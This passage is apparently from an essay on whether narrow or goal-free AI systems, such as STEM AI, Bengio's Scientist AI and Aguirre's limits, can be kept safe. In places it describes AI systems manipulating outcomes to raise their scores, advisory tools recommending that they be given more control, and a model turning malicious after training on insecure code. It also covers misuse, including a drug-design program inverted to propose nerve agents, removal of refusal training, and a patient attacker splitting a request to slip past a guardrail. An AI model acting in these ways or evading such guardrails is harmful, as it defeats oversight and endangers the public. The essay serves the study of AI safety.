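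He also predicted that shallow systems probably wouldn't produce correct science papers within five years. In the summer of 2026, just before the five years were up, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. His prediction is still impossible to score, mainly because it's hard to decide whether Fable is shallow, but also because mathematics isn't quite what he meant by science.

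The evidence from mathematics could support either answer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Alexander Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". That fits Yudkowsky's picture of a shallow system that compensates with a huge memory and a lot of search. But many human breakthroughs also combine known ideas, and deep thinking may consist of finding connections that experts have missed for decades.

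### Could a specialist have done it?

General systems reached this level of skill in mathematics first because their route was easier or better funded, but a specialised system might have reached it too. A company can sell one general model to millions of people who want different things, while a theorem-prover has few customers, so far more money has gone into general models than into any system that does only mathematics. In chess, where programmers have worked on specialised programs for decades, those programs are still the best players.

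A general model has advantages in mathematics. It can read the literature, write programs to test an idea, and discuss a vague hunch with a mathematician like Alpöge. AlphaProof needed people to translate the olympiad problems into Lean, whereas a year after its silver medal, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. But mathematics also suits specialised systems unusually well, because Lean can check formal proofs exactly and with little computation.

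Hassid and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison by training blank networks, which had no earlier training on general text. These scored about 8 to 20 percentage points lower than networks trained on a great deal of it. Adding a small amount of general text, less than a thousandth of the usual quantity, closed between 25% and 84% of the gap in most cases. So a network can learn to solve difficult competition problems with very little general knowledge. Research mathematics is much less like the training examples, so the missing knowledge might matter more there.

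The blank networks still depended on two general language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which had written the solutions the networks learned from. This resembles Drexler's suggestion that developers could use a broad system to make compact specialists. If a network trained this way ever did research mathematics, it would show that the skill can exist without the general abilities of the models it learned from, though developers might still have needed to build a general system first to produce it.

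## Whether limited AI systems would be safe and useful enough

Developers of a limited AI system deliberately restrict its tasks, goals or power to act. Even if a small network trained only on mathematics could do research, people would need to know whether it could do enough of the work they want done, and whether its restrictions would hold once people started using it, before they could rely on it.

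### A scientist that knows nothing about people

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal computations to check that it wasn't considering anything else. A system with no model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking people. Hubinger also thinks that learning to model agents, such as humans, makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

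The best evidence for STEM AI is AlphaFold and AlphaProof, because neither predicting protein structures nor proving theorems requires a model of people. The Sokoban network also supports the proposal, since it planned with rules that apply only to pushing boxes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't, because Claude had learned from text by and about people. Hassid and colleagues' blank networks come closer to supporting it, although they learned from solutions written by general language models.

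The inspection may be the hardest part. Researchers could read the Sokoban network's routes, but they knew what they were looking for, and the network's only input was a small board. Showing that a large network contains no model of people is much harder. Hubinger adds that a system could stay within its subject and still build another system that doesn't. For example, a STEM AI asked to speed up a chemistry simulation might write a learning program, and the original restriction would not limit what that program learned.

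### Predictions without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system is dangerous as an agent only if it has intelligence, goals and enough ways to affect the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be highly intelligent and have the knowledge people have, but no goals. It could act only by giving the probability that a statement is true. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions. The system would keep no memory between questions.

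Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how training could keep an AI system from acquiring goals. Language models learn to continue human text, so they may pick up the drives of the people who wrote it. Their proposed Scientist AI would instead learn that someone wrote a claim, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate question. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people hear it. If developers rewarded a system whenever a bank failed as it had predicted, the system could raise its score by making predictions so alarming that customers withdrew their money. A system that learns only from a fixed set of past data gains nothing from influencing customers in this way.

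They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the most that training could multiply that share. Then

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are only an illustration, and the proof doesn't supply real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would take many errors that all point the same way, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards causing harm.

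The argument against an elaborate hidden plot is plausible, but it leaves out harm from honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. The paper also lists requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled claims but doesn't give a working method.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train the system's main parts. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. So far, there is little evidence about how accurate a Scientist AI's predictions would be.

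Research on doctors gives the idea some support. A doctor who has all the findings can explain an illness without choosing any action, so good explanation doesn't always require planning. The experiment with insecure code supports the worry about imitation, because GPT-4o could only start acting like a malicious person after learning what malicious people are like. Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently capable agents contain world models, but their theorem doesn't apply here because it doesn't establish whether a system with a good world model will become an agent.

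### Two out of three

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow AI systems to have goals and knowledge of people, but not to combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo is intelligent but narrow, a small language model is general but not very capable, and a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do little besides bid. Systems with two of the three would be more useful than these but riskier, and would need careful management. Governments would enforce the limit by capping developers' computing power. Developers of systems with all three would be strictly liable for any harm, but could avoid strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive.

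Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on intelligence tests but couldn't organise a list of errands, which is some evidence that intelligence can exist without the ability to work independently. Evidence that people's practice at one task doesn't transfer to others is less relevant, because training a language model on one subject can change how it behaves in others.

Aguirre himself warns that greatly increasing one property tends to raise the others. In particular, developers may struggle to build a very general and intelligent system that nobody can easily make autonomous. This is a serious problem for his proposal, since general, intelligent and passive systems are probably the most useful ones it allows. He suggests training systems to have little planning ability, or to avoid questions about what to do.

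### Which valuable tasks are bounded

A limited system works best when people can say in advance what counts as success, easily check whether it was achieved, and list the possible actions. Formal proofs meet all three conditions. Diagnosing a patient from complete findings comes close to meeting them, but looking after that patient for a year doesn't, and running a company meets none of them.

Fast, inexpensive checking is especially important for training. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that mathematical systems can generate huge numbers of candidates and score each one almost at once. In biomedicine, every test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. AlphaFold avoided this problem because scientists had already measured so many protein shapes, but no comparable collection exists for most questions about disease.

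A task can also require broad knowledge even if it involves few actions. A self-driving car mostly steers, brakes and accelerates. Aguirre notes that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but thinks that driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road should expect a child to run after it.

People could make the open-ended decisions themselves, with limited systems advising them. Hubinger thinks this would be fairly practical for a small number of important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but impractical for large numbers of small ones. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each, checking one day's decisions takes 50 hours. The person could check a sample instead, but would then have to trust the system with the rest.

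STEM AI also can't help make other AI systems safe, a job many safety researchers care about, because that would require thinking about people and what they want. Hubinger worries that STEM AI could produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

Aguirre thinks people might lose surprisingly little by keeping to limited systems, though he accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer. The length of the delay depends on how much of the research an AI system could do without planning it.

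### From binding to a research programme

Many drugs work by binding to a protein and changing what it does. The simplest useful system would predict how tightly a given molecule binds to a given protein and, like AlphaFold, wouldn't need to plan.

The next step is to design new molecules. A program could try many changes to a molecule and keep those that improve its predicted binding and reduce its predicted toxicity. This is a search through molecules rather than courses of action. The program does plan when it figures out how to make the molecule, working backwards through known reactions until it reaches chemicals a laboratory can buy. Its model only has to cover chemistry, much as AlphaProof's covers only formal proofs.

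Choosing experiments brings planning into the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the Scientist AI look for experiments that would reduce its uncertainty about competing theories the most. If $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $P(t)$ is the probability of theory $t$, the expected gain from an experiment is

$$I = H(\text{outcome}) - \sum_t P(t)\,H(\text{outcome} \mid t).$$

Suppose a drug kills cancer cells and is equally likely to work by blocking protein A or protein B. Researchers could try it on cells that lack protein A. If the drug works through A, it should fail 90% of the time, and if it works through B, 10% of the time. This experiment gives about 0.53 bits of information. Another experiment, for which the two theories predict failure rates of 60% and 40%, gives about 0.03 bits. The system would recommend the first experiment, and people would decide whether to do it.

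This calculation covers only the next experiment and measures only the information that experiment would provide. The most informative experiment might be to give patients an untested drug. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the Scientist AI also check whether proposed experiments are dangerous.

Running the whole research programme is a different kind of task. Someone has to choose the disease, decide when to give up on a protein, divide the budget, and judge when a drug is safe enough to try on people. Some patients will leave the trial, and a competitor may publish first. Nobody can list the possible actions in advance, and it may take ten years to learn whether a decision was right. Gillen's argument is strongest here, because the system would constantly have to notice gaps in its knowledge and fill them.

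| Stage | Where planning enters | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting binding | Nowhere | Choose the protein and the molecules |
| Designing molecules | In working out how to make them | Decide which properties matter and what to make |
| Choosing experiments | In comparing what each would reveal | Approve the experiments and carry them out |
| Running the programme | Throughout, over many years | Set the goal and budget, decide on human trials, and decide when to stop |

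Slow tests make biology hard for AI, but they also mean that human control adds relatively little time. If an experiment takes three weeks, letting people spend an extra day choosing it adds about 5% to the total. Zitnik describes a similar division of labour, in which AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results come in and scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

Automated laboratories could change this. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes early systems that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and use the results to begin the next round. If such a laboratory could do an experiment in an hour, waiting a day for approval would make each round 25 times as long, and scientists would be under pressure to stop requiring approval for every experiment.

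### When people join the parts together

A short program can turn a good predictor into a planner. The program queries the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, takes that action, adds the result to a running record, and repeats. The combined system has goals and a memory, even though the predictor alone has neither. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this to a Scientist AI, deliberately or by accident. The program that organised o3's questions and tests in difficult medical cases shows how much such a program can achieve.

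LawZero's own design also puts a planner around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes installing a software update. The predictor estimates what the update would do, and fixed rules then determine whether the program installs it, asks a person or does something safer. People can read the outer program and its rules, which is an advantage over planning hidden inside a network. But the combination is safe only if the predictor detects the danger and the outer program describes the action accurately.

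Drexler answers that a collection of AI services is not equivalent to one agent with one objective. This is clearly true of many collections. If thousands of customers use the same translator and the same aircraft designer for unrelated purposes, the services have no common goal. But his answer doesn't apply to Carlsmith's company, whose four systems together pursued long-term earnings, and a business has good reason to connect its services that way. Drexler himself writes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such collections need further study.

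Testing each AI system separately isn't enough to show that they are safe together. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that agents which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. For instance, one agent might write instructions it can't carry out, while another carries out any instructions it receives. Franco and Gershenson also prove that no method can predict for every possible agent whether it will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one.

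That result doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. Aguirre wants developers to build systems they can prove things about, for instance that a person can always switch them off. He also wants them to state and justify the probability of failure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. Developers can currently prove only simple properties of short programs, though AI that is good at proving theorems could extend what they can prove.

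### Competition from systems that act

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to carry out each step. It can also use the results of its own actions to learn and to improve how it learns.

How much this matters depends on the task. A chess program that tells a person where to move plays as well as one that moves the pieces itself. But a programming system may need to change some code, run it, read the error message and try again hundreds of times. Few programmers want to copy every change and error message by hand, so AI companies sell systems that do this themselves. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* likewise says that companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

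An AI system that only gives advice might recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all available resources, including the AI system itself. If asked how to shorten a hospital's waiting list, the system might suggest that it manage the appointments. It could suggest this simply because it is good advice, without any wish for power.

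Defenders of limited systems can reply that a language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, before anyone trains it to act. A system that only advises could therefore know nearly as much as an agent. But it would leave users to carry out the tasks themselves. Developers evidently think predicting text isn't enough for their customers, since they also train models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments.

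Drexler's better reply is that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. A drug company rarely has to choose which disease to work on, so it gains little by choosing an afternoon sooner. On this view, AI agents would take over the hundreds of small steps in a task while people continued to set its direction.

The evidence from 2026 is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic employee, reports that the leading AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. That work is open-ended and has great strategic value, so these companies haven't limited AI to bounded tasks. In the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach. A single project can't show how long people will keep making those choices, especially if AI also gets better at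 choosing problems.

Even LawZero plans to go beyond prediction. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the Scientist AI as part of the organization's current research.

Aguirre doesn't expect companies to hold back voluntarily, so his proposal relies on governments. Limited systems would be much more competitive if agents with all three properties were illegal or very expensive to insure. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a few companies make the specialised chips. But he expects the limits to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so they might only work temporarily.

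### Narrow systems in the wrong hands

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at a small American drug company reported changing a drug-design program so that it rewarded molecules it predicted would be toxic instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them, and making and using a chemical weapon takes much more than a formula. But the program could be dangerous without having goals of its own, because people supplied the goal.

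Preventing AI systems from seeking power therefore does not stop people with harmful aims from using them. Aguirre recognises this and suggests that an expert virology system should face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. He also points out that anyone who wants chemical weapons today has to find chemists willing to help. An AI system could replace those chemists and would be less likely to refuse. Its developers can train it to reject such requests, but if they publish the system for anyone to download and modify, users can probably remove that training.

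STEM AI would have no information about people, so it couldn't infer why someone was asking about a toxin, and developers would need a separate system to screen requests. The Scientist AI could do this screening, since it would have information about people and could predict what they might do with an answer.

In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when

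$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of harm with the answer, $p_0$ is the probability without it, and $\alpha$ is the limit that the developers set. If an answer raised the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference would be about 2.3, and a guardrail with a limit of 2 would withhold it.

A patient attacker could ask a hundred questions that each raise the probability only slightly. The guardrail would have to consider them together, but the Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions. That makes it less likely to become an agent, but some other program would then have to track what each user had asked.
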